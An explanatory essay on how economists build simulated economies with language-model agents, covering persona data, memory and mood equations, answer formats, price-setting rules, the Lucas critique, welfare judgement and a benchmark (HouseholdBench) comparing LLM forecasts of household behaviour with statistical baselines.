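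On AITRAP, an online platform that opened in October 2026, language models do act as themselves. Its 22 accounts, each run by a different commercial model, earn credits by adding steps of reasoning to shared problems. They added about 96,000 steps in nine days. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) compares the rewards the platform announced with those its code paid. The platform announced a tenfold reward for extending a long chain of reasoning. The code paid a bonus of nine times the standard 20 credits, but only when a contribution met four conditions and, it appears, only after another account had extended that contribution. Of the 354 contributions that met the four conditions, 36 earned the bonus. One of the two researchers created and runs the platform, which gave them full access to the data but also a stake in the findings.

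A simulation can have the same kind of mismatch, because the modeller writes the prompt and the equations separately. The prompt in *From Heard to Lived Opinions* describes tax rates that depend on a household's income, but the equation taxes the cash the household holds. The prompt therefore gives a household no reason to save less, even though the tax falls on its savings.

### Where the personas come from

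For EconAI, Liu and colleagues took ages from the US census for people aged 18 to 60 and drew wages from a distribution adjusted to match 2018 tax filings. The language model then proposed ten job titles for each tenth of the income range. The procedure draws ages and wages separately, so an 18-year-old is as likely to earn a top wage as a 50-year-old. The simulated population may therefore match the country's ages and wages but not the relationship between them.

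*From Heard to Lived Opinions* uses a public dataset of synthetic Americans, designed to match real distributions, and randomly assigns each person one of two opposites, such as introverted or extroverted, for each of five personality traits. Personality is therefore unrelated to age or job.

Survey records of real households avoid this problem because each record keeps one household's characteristics together. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the starting profiles of its simulated households from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. Its simulator, AgentEconomy, also contains firms, a government, a bank, a labour market and a goods market. A research assistant, also called AgentEconomist, searches more than 13,000 academic papers, helps the user turn an initial idea into a hypothesis, and then sets up and runs the simulation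 in AgentEconomy.

In one session, a researcher asked whether government support for innovation raises household consumption. The simulated households' income rose by 27.9 percent, but their consumption rose by only 4.3 percent. Real households in the Swedish tax data raised their spending roughly in line with lasting increases in income. The simulated households therefore seem to save too much despite their realistic starting profiles, unless they treated the gain as temporary.

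Accurate personas also help less when there are few of them. Chen and colleagues describe a representative session with five households, which takes about 20 minutes and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Five households cannot reflect the variety of a national survey, however accurate each profile is. The published experiments on these systems vary memory, language models and population size but keep the source of personas fixed, so nobody knows how much the source matters.

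### What the agent sees and remembers

In EconAI, each household has a long-term store of event summaries and a short-term record of recent events. It also has the mood score mentioned earlier, which Liu and colleagues update every quarter:

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Nₜ

Here S is the household's mood, N is the language model's newest rating of the economy, and λ sets how slowly old ratings fade. By choosing λ, the modeller decides how long a recession affects a household's mood. Liu and colleagues give a range of 0.8 to 0.95 for λ. The influence of a bad quarter halves in about nine months at 0.8 and in almost three and a half years at 0.95.

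When a household's confidence is low, two more equations change the language model's answers:

work ← σ(work − θS)

spending ← σ(spending + βS)

The numbers θ and β set how strongly mood matters. The symbol σ usually stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If it does here, then even with a neutral mood score, a willingness to work of 0.94 becomes 0.72, and a household that wants to spend nothing spends half. If σ only limits values to between 0 and 1, both values stay the same. The choice of function could therefore change unemployment among these households from 6 to 28 percent.

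Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the design in ten-year runs. Unemployment fluctuated sharply without the memory of past events and became more volatile without the mood score. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, made memories fade along the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. Their system, SAMAS, also gives each agent a measure of how risky the economy seems and pools the experience of similar agents, such as people in the same line of work. It caught 70.9 percent of yearly turning points between boom and recession, compared with 60.1 percent for a simpler language-model system. SAMAS adds all three features at once, so the comparison cannot show whether memory made the difference. Leakage is also a concern, because the models' training data may describe the recessions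 they were timing.

In the Pokhara simulation, removing memory had no detectable effect on wealth, inequality or any other economic outcome. But Regmi and colleagues had only six matched pairs of runs, and each run lasted two simulated weeks, which is too short for a memory of last year's recession to matter much. The agents also used their memory tools for only about 5 percent of their actions.

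Modellers can also process an agent's experiences before the language model receives them. Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *EconSimulacra*, simulated 30 households, a shop and a pizza restaurant for nine days. Hand-written rules convert each household's recent experience into levels of hunger, fatigue, money worries, lack of sleep and crowding, which go into the prompt. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to reproduce a pattern from real cities, where a restaurant's sales rise with online attention but then level off, partly because crowds put people off. They fitted the curve

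sales = a × posts² + b × posts + c

where "posts" is the daily number of messages mentioning pizza. Levelling off requires a negative a.

With the hand-written rules, a was negative for all four language models they tried, and −0.337 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They then replaced the rules with the raw record of experiences. This changed a to +0.240 for GPT-OSS-120B and also made it positive for the other three, though none of these positive values differed reliably from zero. The language models had the same facts in both versions, so the levelling off depended on the rules that the modellers had written.

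### The form of the answer

EconAgent's model returns a share of the household's money. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, the model picks "low", "medium" or "high" consumption, and the program draws a random number from a fixed range for that level. The ranges are 5 to 6 units of goods for low, 6 to 7 for medium and 7 to 8 for high.

This format limits the marginal propensity to consume before the simulation starts, and a better language model or a more realistic persona could not change that limit. No household can increase its purchases by more than 3 units, however much money it receives. At the sample prompt's price of 1.64 per unit, 3 units cost about 5, so a household that receives 1,000 can spend at most half a percent of it in that period.

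In Wu and colleagues' simulation of retail customers, a language model chooses a product and a quantity. They shuffle the list of products because language models tend to favour whatever comes first. An ordinary language model matched the customer's real choice about 20 percent of the time. After further training on sales records drawn from data on 119,252 customers, their two main versions reached 70 and 77.5 percent. A rival system picked products slightly better, at 80 percent, but made much larger errors in the quantities. A model that picks well from a list may therefore still be poor at choosing amounts, which is the skill a macroeconomic simulation needs.

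Their design also corrects the model's answers. If the simulated customers together buy more or less than real records show, a fitted function moves the distribution of their answers towards the real one. This makes the totals more accurate, but part of the behaviour then comes from the fitted function.

### Which actors follow rules

Modellers usually give a language model to the household first. Hashimoto and colleagues also gave one to the shop in their simulation, but had the restaurant follow rules, including a 40 percent discount on pizza from 23 to 25 December. They wanted to study the discount, so they needed to control it. In AgentEconomy, language models also help to set firms' prices.

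The Pokhara simulation shows how much can depend on who sets prices. Regmi and colleagues let business owners change their prices and wages, and compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. With more tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because about 50 percent more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3 percent, which could be chance, so they fell from 90 to 20 percent of revenue. Agents changed about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 menu prices whether tourists were few or many.

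In EconAgent, an equation raises prices and wages each month that there is a shortage. In Pokhara, prices stay the same unless an owner chooses the price-setting action from a list of 19. Agents chose it about 18 times in a run with some 28,000 actions, so it is hard to tell whether the owners thought their prices were right or never considered them. Reminding owners that they can raise wages might change the result, but Regmi and colleagues did not test this.

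In economic simulations, governments and central banks mostly follow rules that never change during a run. Han and colleagues used language models to sort 737 papers on simulated economies, published since 1950, by what the simulated agents and institutions can do. They found few simulations in which laws, contracts or market rules change in response to events.

### Answers the household cannot afford

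A language model can propose spending more money than the household has. EconAgent's format prevents this because the model gives spending as a share of what the household has, and that share cannot exceed the whole. If the model instead gives an amount or an order, the program needs a rule for handling infeasible answers.

The modeller has to choose what happens when an agent tries to spend more than it has. In an example by Han and colleagues, the program rejects any action that exceeds the agent's budget and records the failure before the market sets prices. Lengnick's rule instead reduces the purchase to what the household can afford. Suppose 100 households have $1,000 each, 90 of them want to spend $800 each, and the other 10 ask for $1,200 of goods each. If the program trims the excessive orders to $1,000, total spending is $82,000. If it rejects them, spending is $72,000, or 12 percent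 less. A language model's arithmetic errors could therefore cause what looks like a recession if orders are rejected. In Pokhara, about 13 percent of attempted purchases failed.

*From Heard to Lived Opinions* limits spending less strictly. Each household's cash falls by what it buys and rises by what it earns, and the published equations set no minimum balance. Even "low" consumption is at least 5 units, so a household with no money keeps buying.

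It also doesn't deduct wages from any account of the firm or add purchases to one. The total amount of money therefore grows whenever wages and government payments exceed purchases and taxes. Regmi and colleagues instead recorded every rupee. Apart from the grants in the windfall experiment, money could enter only from tourists and leave only to the government, and a second program checked that each agent's balance matched its transactions. These records let them establish that the tourists' money had stayed with the businesses and had not been lost through an error in the code.

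### The model, its randomness and the order of moves

Regmi and colleagues also replaced the language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, and kept the town and the agents the same. Median wealth fell by 22.9 percent and inequality rose. Each outcome they measured changed in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs.

Some of this may have little to do with economic judgement. The new model failed about twice as often when using tools for economic actions such as buying food, and it needed different technical settings to work at all. A third model, Mistral-Small, produced errors that halted every run within four simulated hours. An early check with only three tools found no failures in gpt-oss-20b, so a small trial can miss problems that appear in the full simulation.

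Chen and Chen found much less difference. Their measure of how closely the simulated economy's ups and downs match real ones was 81.5 percent with GPT-3.5, 82.3 with DeepSeek and 82.5 with Grok-3. But two economies can score equally well on this measure and still differ in how rich their households are. In Hashimoto and colleagues' pizza experiment, all four models produced the levelling off, but its size varied, with a ranging from −0.085 to −0.416.

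The modeller has to choose a temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model gives its less likely answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "medium" 70 percent of the time, "low" 20 percent and "high" 10 percent. At 0.7, the temperature in *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, the shares become 81, 14 and 5 percent. At 0, the answer is always "medium". Lowering the temperature makes runs easier to repeat but removes differences between households with similar prompts.

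The modeller must also decide who moves first. Hashimoto and colleagues collect everyone's actions before they update the simulated world. In Pokhara, agents act at different moments within each hour. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions*, households take turns, and the price changes after each one:

new price = price × [1 + 0.2 × (consumption − production)/production]

Suppose the price is 1.00 and a rich household chooses low work and high consumption. With the paper's starting values and the middle of each range, it consumes 7.5 units and produces about 5, so the price rises to 1.10. A poor household that moves next pays 10 percent more per unit than if it had moved first. The higher price also appears in its prompt, so it may make a different decision.

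### One household, two specifications

A nurse takes home $4,000 this month, has $12,000 in savings and normally spends $3,200. A modeller could ask the language model what share of this month's income the nurse will spend, since many people budget from their pay. The right answer is 0.80, because $3,200 is four-fifths of $4,000. Another modeller could follow EconAgent and ask for the share of the nurse's income and savings combined, which lets people live on savings when they lose their pay. The right answer is then 0.20, because $3,200 is a fifth of $16,000.

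Now the nurse receives an unexpected $1,000, and in both simulations the model repeats its earlier answer. Under the first wording, the nurse spends 80 percent of $5,000, or $4,000, and the marginal propensity to consume is 0.80. Under the second, the nurse spends 20 percent of $17,000, or $3,400, and the marginal propensity to consume is 0.20. The second figure looks more realistic, but the nurse keeps spending a fifth of what is left each month, and so spends $488 of the windfall within three months. Most estimates of what real households spend in that time are between $150 and $250.

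The model could change its answer, but if answers come in steps of 0.02, as in EconAgent, each step is worth $100 under the first wording and $340 under the second. Under the second wording, the nurse can spend an extra $200 or an extra $540, but no amount in between. Confusing income with savings would be worse. Liu and colleagues define EconAI's spending answer as a share of income, but their equation for demand multiplies it by savings, so the nurse's 0.80 would mean spending $9,600 in a month.

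The choice of wording also affects demand and prices. Suppose 100 such nurses live in EconAgent's environment, where supply at first equals demand, and each receives the $1,000. Under the first wording, total demand rises from $320,000 to $400,000, and the price rises by at most 2 percent. Under the second, demand rises to $340,000, and the price rises by at most 0.6 percent.

The wording even affects the slope of the Phillips curve. Suppose there is no windfall and 10 of the nurses stop working. Under the first wording, those 10 have no income and buy nothing, so demand and output both fall by 10 percent and wages stay the same. Under the second, each of them still spends $2,400 from savings, and the resulting shortage raises wages by up to 0.4 percent.

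## How does such an economy differ from a representative-agent model?

Much of the difference comes from agent-based modelling in general, since the language model changes only how each agent decides. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, notes that agent-based models typically drop three assumptions that mainstream models of varied households keep: rational expectations, optimisation and market clearing (prices at which supply equals demand). Lengnick's households did without all three.

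| | Representative agent | HANK | Fixed-rule agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One household | Many households | Many agents | Many agents, often run by one language model |
| Objective | Utility function | Utility function | Usually none | None, unless the prompt gives one |
| Expectations | Rational | Rational | A simple rule, or none | Inferred from the prompt and training text |
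| Markets | Clear | Clear | Need not clear | Need not clear |
| Totals | One choice, scaled up | Sum of choices | Sum of choices | Sum of choices |
| Solution | Find the equilibrium | Find the equilibrium | Run it forward | Run it forward |
| Behavioural parameters | Estimated or set from data | Estimated or set from data | Set by the modeller, sometimes from data | Mostly inside the language model |
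| Welfare | Utility | Utility of each household | A separate measure | A separate measure, or utility in the prompt |
| Exact repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same random seed | Not guaranteed |

Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models already have many different households, some of which spend much of a windfall. An economist who wants only those two features doesn't need a language model. Solving a HANK model still requires finding an equilibrium. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a basic version in which the equilibrium is the interest rate at which households want to save exactly as much capital as firms want to use. A computer can guess a rate, work out every household's saving, compare the total with what firms want, and adjust the guess until the two match. A simulation with LLM agents runs the next month without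 this search.

The gap may narrow further. Moll would let households forecast prices directly, instead of first forecasting the distribution of wealth. They would still optimise in markets that clear. Farmer also sees some convergence, because mainstream models now include hand-to-mouth households to match the data. But he expects the two approaches to develop in parallel.

### A tax rebate with one household

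Suppose the government borrows to send every household $1,000 and repays the debt with a tax next year. At 4 percent interest, the tax is $1,040 per household, which is worth $1,000 today. The representative household therefore keeps its old spending plan, which still satisfies its Euler equation, and uses the whole rebate to buy the new government bonds. Demand for bonds rises exactly as much as supply, so the interest rate stays at 4 percent and nothing else changes. Economists call this result Ricardian equivalence.

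The equilibrium has more work to do if the government repays the debt by cutting its own purchases next year. The household is now richer, and at 4 percent it would like to spend about $38 more this year. But suppose that output is fixed and the household already buys all the goods available to it, worth $50,000. The interest rate then has to rise until the household is willing to wait. Next year the household can have 50,000 + 1,000(1 + r), because the government buys less. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 1/1.04, the Euler equation becomes

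[50,000 + 1,000(1 + r)] / 50,000 = (1 + r)/1.04

and r comes to 6.2 percent. The rebate has raised the interest rate and left this year's spending where it was. In a New Keynesian model, where firms are slow to change prices, output could rise as well.

### The same rebate with 100 LLM agents

Li and colleagues gave EconAgent a government that never borrows. A modeller who wants a rebate therefore has to add it, then decide whether a tax follows and whether to mention that tax in the prompt. Households have little reason to save for a tax they aren't told about, and they may spend the rebate even if they are told.

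Suppose 100 households each spend $3,200 a month in a market where supply equals demand, and each then receives an extra $1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the language model answers in dollars. Sixty households don't change their spending, 30 spend $400 more and 10 spend the whole $1,000. Total demand rises by $22,000, from $320,000 to $342,000, so the average marginal propensity to consume is 0.22. Demand now exceeds supply by 22,000/342,000, or 6.4 percent of demand. EconAgent's rule then raises the price by up to 0.64 percent and wages by up to 0.32 percent.

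Output in EconAgent depends only on how many households work, so the extra $22,000 of orders goes unfilled. As in the fixed-output example above, total consumption doesn't rise this month, but here the cause is a shortage of goods rather than a higher interest rate. Next month, the prompts show the new prices, wages and savings, and the language model answers again. If households kept ordering the same dollar amount, the shortage would take more than a year to halve, because price changes close only about a twentieth of the gap in an average month. The rebate could also make some households less willing to work. If five of them didn't work, output would fall by 5 percent.

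An average of 0.22 would be much closer to what real households do than the representative household's zero. But realistic answers from households don't guarantee realistic totals. In *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2025) put the high MPCs that leading studies had estimated from the 2008 American tax rebates into a standard macroeconomic model, and calculated what would have happened without the rebates. In the model, consumption would have fallen sharply in spring and summer 2008 and mostly recovered in September, which they considered implausible given the forecasts and accounts of the time. They also showed that the usual method had overestimated the MPCs. EconAgent couldn't provide a similar check, because its output doesn't respond to spending.

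A related experiment on government borrowing simulates households with a neural network trained on household records, not a language model. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) placed these simulated households in a conventional set of economic equations. When the government borrowed more at the start, the simulation reproduced some short-run responses of a standard life-cycle model, including higher consumption and lower investment. Agreement with another model doesn't show that real households would respond the same way.

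### Do LLM agents answer the Lucas critique?

Unlike a household that follows a fixed rule, an LLM agent can read that a tax cut is permanent. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that LLM agents are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new policy. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, make much the same argument. Adaptive agents aren't new; *ADAGE* (2025), for example, proposes agent-based models whose agents learn as conditions change. But agents that learn by trial and error need experience of a new policy, while an LLM agent can respond to a description of it in its prompt.

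Horton and colleagues used a language model to simulate how an employer responds to a minimum wage. The model played an employer hiring a dishwasher and chose among applicants with different experience and wage demands. The researchers then imposed a minimum of $15 an hour, which raised any lower demand to $15. Without being refitted, the model shifted on average towards more experienced applicants, as real employers had done in an earlier field experiment. But when the prompt also gave a reference wage of $12, the minimum wage had a larger effect on both pay and experience. One explanation is that the model had been assuming a reference wage of its own. Horton and colleagues point out that human subjects might do so too.

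The main objection is that a language model also learned how people respond to policy from text written under earlier policies, which is the kind of relationship Lucas distrusted. The text has an advantage over spending records because it includes people reasoning about policies that nobody adopted. How serious the objection is depends on whether the model has learned something general. Horton and colleagues compare a student who has memorised the answer to one game with a student who has learned what an equilibrium is and can apply the idea to new games. They think language models are often more like the second student.

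Horton and colleagues also discuss a less encouraging example, in which other researchers trained a language model on taxi rides in New York. The model predicted routes accurately, but the street map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included invented ones, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers introduced detours. A new policy is like a detour. Horton and colleagues reply that a driver with a few explicit rules and regular updates about the road ahead can manage without a perfect map. This is a reasonable answer when the modeller knows which rules people follow, but if the modeller has to write those rules into the prompt, the simulation again depends on the modeller's theory of behaviour.

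The wording of a prompt can affect agents' answers as much as the policy being simulated. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), an epidemiological study, three language models predicted drug-related behaviour for 224 personas under two housing conditions. The researchers then paraphrased the prompt and checked whether housing still changed each answer in the same direction. For overdoses, the direction matched for every persona with DeepSeek v3.2, but for only 49 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Mismatches include changes from some effect to none as well as reversals.

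Other results depend less on wording. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) found that an epidemic simulation held up when its prompts changed, and Horton and colleagues' findings about the fairness of price rises held across dozens of variations. Some sensitivity is realistic, because people treat a tax refund, a gift card and ordinary income differently. It is a problem when two descriptions of a policy mean the same thing but produce different effects. A modeller can detect this only by testing several versions of each policy.

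The usual answer to Lucas is to rely on tastes, which policy presumably doesn't change. A language model's weights also stay fixed when a simulated government changes a tax, but that isn't enough to answer Lucas, because the 0.9 in Lengnick's rule stays fixed too. The model's responses must keep matching people's after the change, and no stated preferences tie the two together. Adding preferences to the prompt is only a limited help. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that telling a model to be more risk-averse also activated unrelated concepts inside it, which can distort its economic reasoning. It was also hard to produce smooth changes in behaviour through prompts, whereas a modeller can raise a risk-aversion parameter by any amount.

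Expectations cause a similar difficulty. Moll wants households' beliefs about prices to respond to policy, and also to agree roughly with the prices the model produces once conditions are familiar. An LLM agent can respond to an announcement, but its beliefs come largely from text about real economies, which may work differently from the simulated one. EconAgent doesn't make households learn its price rule, although their memories could let them. An LLM's beliefs may be inconsistent even about the real economy. Anesti, Hill and Joseph of the Bank of England, in a paper for the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics* session, report that GPT-3.5 followed household surveys at short horizons but lacked a consistent model of consumer price inflation.

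LLM agents therefore improve on fixed rules but do not resolve the critique. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates bank depositors with a language model, recommends treating such behaviour as "a conservative prior rather than as a settled structural model". Models with stated preferences also have a weakness, because the modeller simply assumes that those preferences stay the same after a policy change. Both kinds of model need testing against real changes in policy.

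### The case for equations

Equations make it easier to find out why a model gives a particular answer. An economist who doubts that households foresee future taxes, or that they can borrow freely, can change that assumption and solve the model again. But if 100 LLM agents spend an average of 22 cents per dollar, the economist can't trace that result to any single line of the program.

Horton and colleagues write that many economists already distrust simulations because the same researcher programs the agents and reports what they do. They argue that this objection applies less to LLM agents, since the language model determines much of the behaviour. But a researcher can still try prompts until one gives the desired result. Horton and colleagues therefore recommend reporting many versions of the prompt and publishing the code.

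Economists also want parameters that data can identify, meaning that different values would predict different observations. They can then estimate a household's patience, for example, and debate the estimate. Simulated answers can make such estimates worse. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used language-model choices to estimate consumer demand in a large survey experiment. The raw choices increased the error, but correcting them with 10 percent of the human data reduced it. In a separate field experiment, they fitted the correction on 10 percent of regions and estimated an effect of −0.65 percentage points in the rest, compared with −0.60 in the full human experiment. The correction requires human data, so this approach is hard to apply to a policy that nobody has tried.

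Structural models can also calculate exact answers cheaply. *Optimal allocations to heterogeneous agents with an application to stimulus checks* (2022) used 67,070,640 separate marginal propensities to consume from a structural model to calculate who should have received the 2008 rebates. The government could have achieved the same rise in consumption with 2 percent less money while keeping the actual maximum payments. At EconAgent's cost of about a tenth of a cent per answer, getting that many answers from a language model would cost roughly $67,000.

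A modeller can also repeat a run of an equation-based simulation exactly. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, reran a rule-based economy with the same random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random draws, and recovered the main results exactly. In a simulation with LLM agents, the seed may fix the environment's draws but not the language model's answers. Saxena and colleagues average over repeated runs for this reason. Companies also withdraw old models, including the versions of GPT-3 used in Horton and colleagues' first draft. A modeller can save every answer and replay the run, but testing a new policy requires new answers from the model.

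This matters most when a policy's effect is small. Suppose each of the 100 households' spending varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of $400. The difference in total spending between a run with the rebate and a run without it then has a standard deviation of about $5,700. The $22,000 effect is easy to see in a single pair of runs. If the rebate were $100 and the effect $2,200, the modeller would need about 27 pairs for the effect to be twice its standard error.

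### Judging welfare without a utility function

A government considering a rebate can use a utility function to judge whether people would be better off, which higher spending alone doesn't show. With logarithmic utility, an extra $1,000 adds 0.049 to the utility of a household that spends $20,000 a year and 0.012 to that of a household that spends $80,000, so the poorer household gains about four times as much. A HANK model can add up these gains and subtract the losses from later taxes and any extra work.

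A simulation with LLM agents produces spending, savings and hours of work, but no measure of what they are worth to the household. The modeller can apply a utility function afterwards, but the agents weren't maximising it, so some of their choices will lower their measured welfare. If an agent saves its whole rebate when the function implies it should have spent half, it may have made a mistake, or it may value security more than the function assumes. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, and the two have different implications for policy.

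Another option is to put the utility function in the prompt. *LLM Economist* (2025) gives its workers utility functions and can therefore compare its taxes with the schedules that economic theory recommends. The language model then has to solve the household's problem, and it may solve it badly. Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, gave five models a utility function, an income and an interest rate, and asked how much to spend during working life and retirement. The best plan was to spend about 726,000 units while working and 800,000 in retirement. About 91 percent of DeepSeek-V3's answers were within 5 percent of that plan, compared with less than 4 percent of Llama-3.1-405B's. Newer models would probably do better, but a language model that solved the problem perfectly would behave like the textbook household and save its whole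 rebate.

Modellers can also score the economy on a list of outcomes. Fernández Salguero's rule-based simulation compares a central planner with two kinds of market on eleven measures, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption, and tries many sets of weights for them. The planner scored best with every set. But the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner could never lose points on that measure, and varying the weights couldn't reveal this problem.

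A representative-agent model has a utility function, but its welfare judgements can also be wrong. Kirman showed that the representative household can prefer one outcome when everyone it represents prefers another. The case for judging welfare with equations rather than language-model agents is therefore stronger for heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models, which keep a separate utility function for each household. The economist still has to choose how much weight to give each household's gain.

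## Do language models predict what real households do and expect?

Several large surveys interview the same people more than once, so researchers can directly check LLM agents' predictions. They can describe a person to a language model as of one interview, ask it to predict what the person will report at the next, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of this kind.

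The test uses six American surveys. One records household spending in detail, another covers work and pay, and two, from the University of Michigan and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cover people's expectations. The other two are the national census and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which is the source of AgentEconomist's household profiles. Huang and colleagues used 21.7 million observations to build 32 tasks on spending, income, work, housing and beliefs about the economy. They tested 13 language models on up to 200 records per task. Eight of the models were from OpenAI and Anthropic, and five had downloadable weights.

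One prompt describes a 48-year-old widow in the urban South in December 2001, whose income over the past year was $28,500. The model has to predict her spending in the latest three months, which was actually $4,643. The prompt gives her spending in the three three-month periods before that ($4,797, $3,966 and $4,046), along with recent figures for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. It also mentions that year's tax rebates, of which she received $300 in the latest three months and $300 in the three months before.

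Huang and colleagues compared the language models with two simpler forecasters. The first, a no-change baseline, predicts that a household will do what it did last time, so it predicts that the widow will spend $4,046. The second, gradient-boosted trees, is a standard statistical method for data in rows and columns that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues trained the trees separately for each task, on up to 400,000 records containing the same facts that the language models received as text. The language models had no special training for the tasks.

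### Three measures of error

Eighteen tasks require an amount, such as dollars spent. For these, Huang and colleagues divide the model's total error by that of the no-change baseline:

relative error = Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ|ỹᵢ − yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is what household i reported, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ỹᵢ is the no-change prediction, which serves as the baseline. A value below 1 means the model beats the baseline. The baseline misses the widow's spending by $597, so a model that missed it by $300 would score about 0.5 on her record.

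Nine tasks require a category, such as employed or unemployed. The measure for these is macro-F1. For each category, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that category that are right, and recall R is the share of people in that category whom the model identifies. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the categories. Rare outcomes therefore count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

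In the other five tasks, the model predicts probabilities, such as a person's estimate of their chance of losing their job. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and reported probabilities. If a person reports a 50 percent chance of losing the job and the model predicts 15 percent, the error is 0.35. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

### Better than no change, but behind the trees

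The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, predicted amounts with 12.2 percent less error than the no-change baseline, and the trees had 19 percent less. If the baseline missed a household's spending by an average of $1,000, Fable would miss by $878 and the trees by $811. Most of the error remains with either method, which suggests that much of what households do is hard to predict from records like these. Fable achieved about two thirds of the trees' improvement without seeing any of their training records.

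On categories, Fable scored 0.413, close to the trees' 0.432 and well above the baseline's 0.315. The other leading proprietary models scored slightly lower than Fable. The open-weight models did worse, and on amounts none of them beat the baseline by more than half a percent. This matters for simulations because modellers often choose smaller open models to keep down the cost of thousands of decisions.

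No model beat the baseline on probabilities, and neither did the trees. People often repeat their earlier answers. In the four ordinary probability tasks, 27 percent of answers exactly matched the person's previous one. One 40-year-old in the New York Fed's survey put the chance of losing their job at 50 percent two months in a row, so a model that predicts a more usual probability for a full-time worker is far off for this person. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than the baseline when people had changed their answers, but did worse when people hadn't, by more than enough to cancel the gain.

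Leakage doesn't seem to explain the good results. Huang and colleagues found no large, systematic drop in accuracy on records released after 16 February 2026, later than most of the models' training text. They also checked Fable, whose training text runs to June 2026, on 454 records released from July. Models are unlikely to have memorised individual survey answers, but they may have learned average results from published research. The tests on the 2001 and 2008 rebates can't rule this out, because economists published well-known studies of both long before these models existed.

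### Predicting spending after a rebate

Fourteen of the 32 tasks involve a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, such as a rebate, a lost job or a surprise in inflation. The baseline for these tasks assumes no response. On the ten that require an amount, Fable reduced the error by 13.6 percent, Claude Opus 5 by 9.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.7 percent, similar to their gains on ordinary tasks. The trees reduced it by 21 percent, but they had trained on records of other households facing the same policy, and such records don't exist for a policy that no government has tried.

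These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about policy than they look. The widow's spending rose by $597 in the months when she received $300. If she spent a typical 15 to 25 percent of the payment on non-durable goods and services, the rebate explains only $45 to $75 of that rise. The rest came from ordinary variation in her spending. A forecaster who didn't know about the rebate could average her three earlier figures and predict $4,270. That prediction would miss by $373, an error 37 percent smaller than the no-change baseline's.

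One household is weak evidence about the average, but across all the rebate records, too, a model can beat the baseline by predicting normal spending well while getting the effect of the payment wrong. To test whether the model gets the effect right, a researcher would have to compare its predictions for similar households with and without a payment, then check the result against the actual difference in spending. For simulating a stimulus programme, that difference matters more than the level of spending.

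### A raise and a job search

Some of the largest errors could lead a simulation to overstate household spending. In one task, models predict what share of a hypothetical 10 percent increase in income a household would spend or donate. The median household in the New York Fed's survey answered 5 percent, while three leading models, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, predicted 30 to 40 percent. The textbook household would spend the whole increase, because the survey question describes it as permanent. For a household with an income of $50,000, the increase is $5,000 a year. The median survey answer implies spending or donating $250 of that, and the models' predictions imply $1,500 to $2,000.

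Part of the gap may come from the wording. The survey's respondents divide the raise among spending or donating, saving or investing, and paying off debt. The models' prompt mentions only spending or donating, with no cue for the other two uses. It also describes the change as unexpected without calling it permanent.

The survey answers may not be a good guide to behaviour either. In the Swedish tax data, people's spending moved roughly in line with lasting changes in income, which is far closer to the textbook than to 5 percent. People may underestimate how much of a raise they will end up spending. The models' predictions would then fall between what people report and what they do. Answers also differ between gains and losses, which the textbook household treats alike. One 36-year-old would spend 1 percent of a gain but cut spending by 70 percent of an equal loss.

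In the second case, the model receives a description of an unemployed person and predicts whether that person will be employed, unemployed or outside the labour force a month later. The same three models predicted that 94 to 100 percent of the people in the test would still be unemployed, but only half were. The models also failed to identify anyone who left the labour force.

A forecaster can have a good reason to make this mistake. Suppose that of 100 unemployed people, 50 stay unemployed, 25 find jobs and 25 stop looking. If the prompt doesn't reveal who will find work, the safest prediction for each person is "unemployed". That prediction is right 50 times, while guessing at random in the correct proportions is right only about 38 times. On macro-F1, however, the random guesses score higher, at 0.33. Predicting "unemployed" for everyone scores 0.22, the average of 0.67 for the unemployed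 and zero for each of the other two groups.

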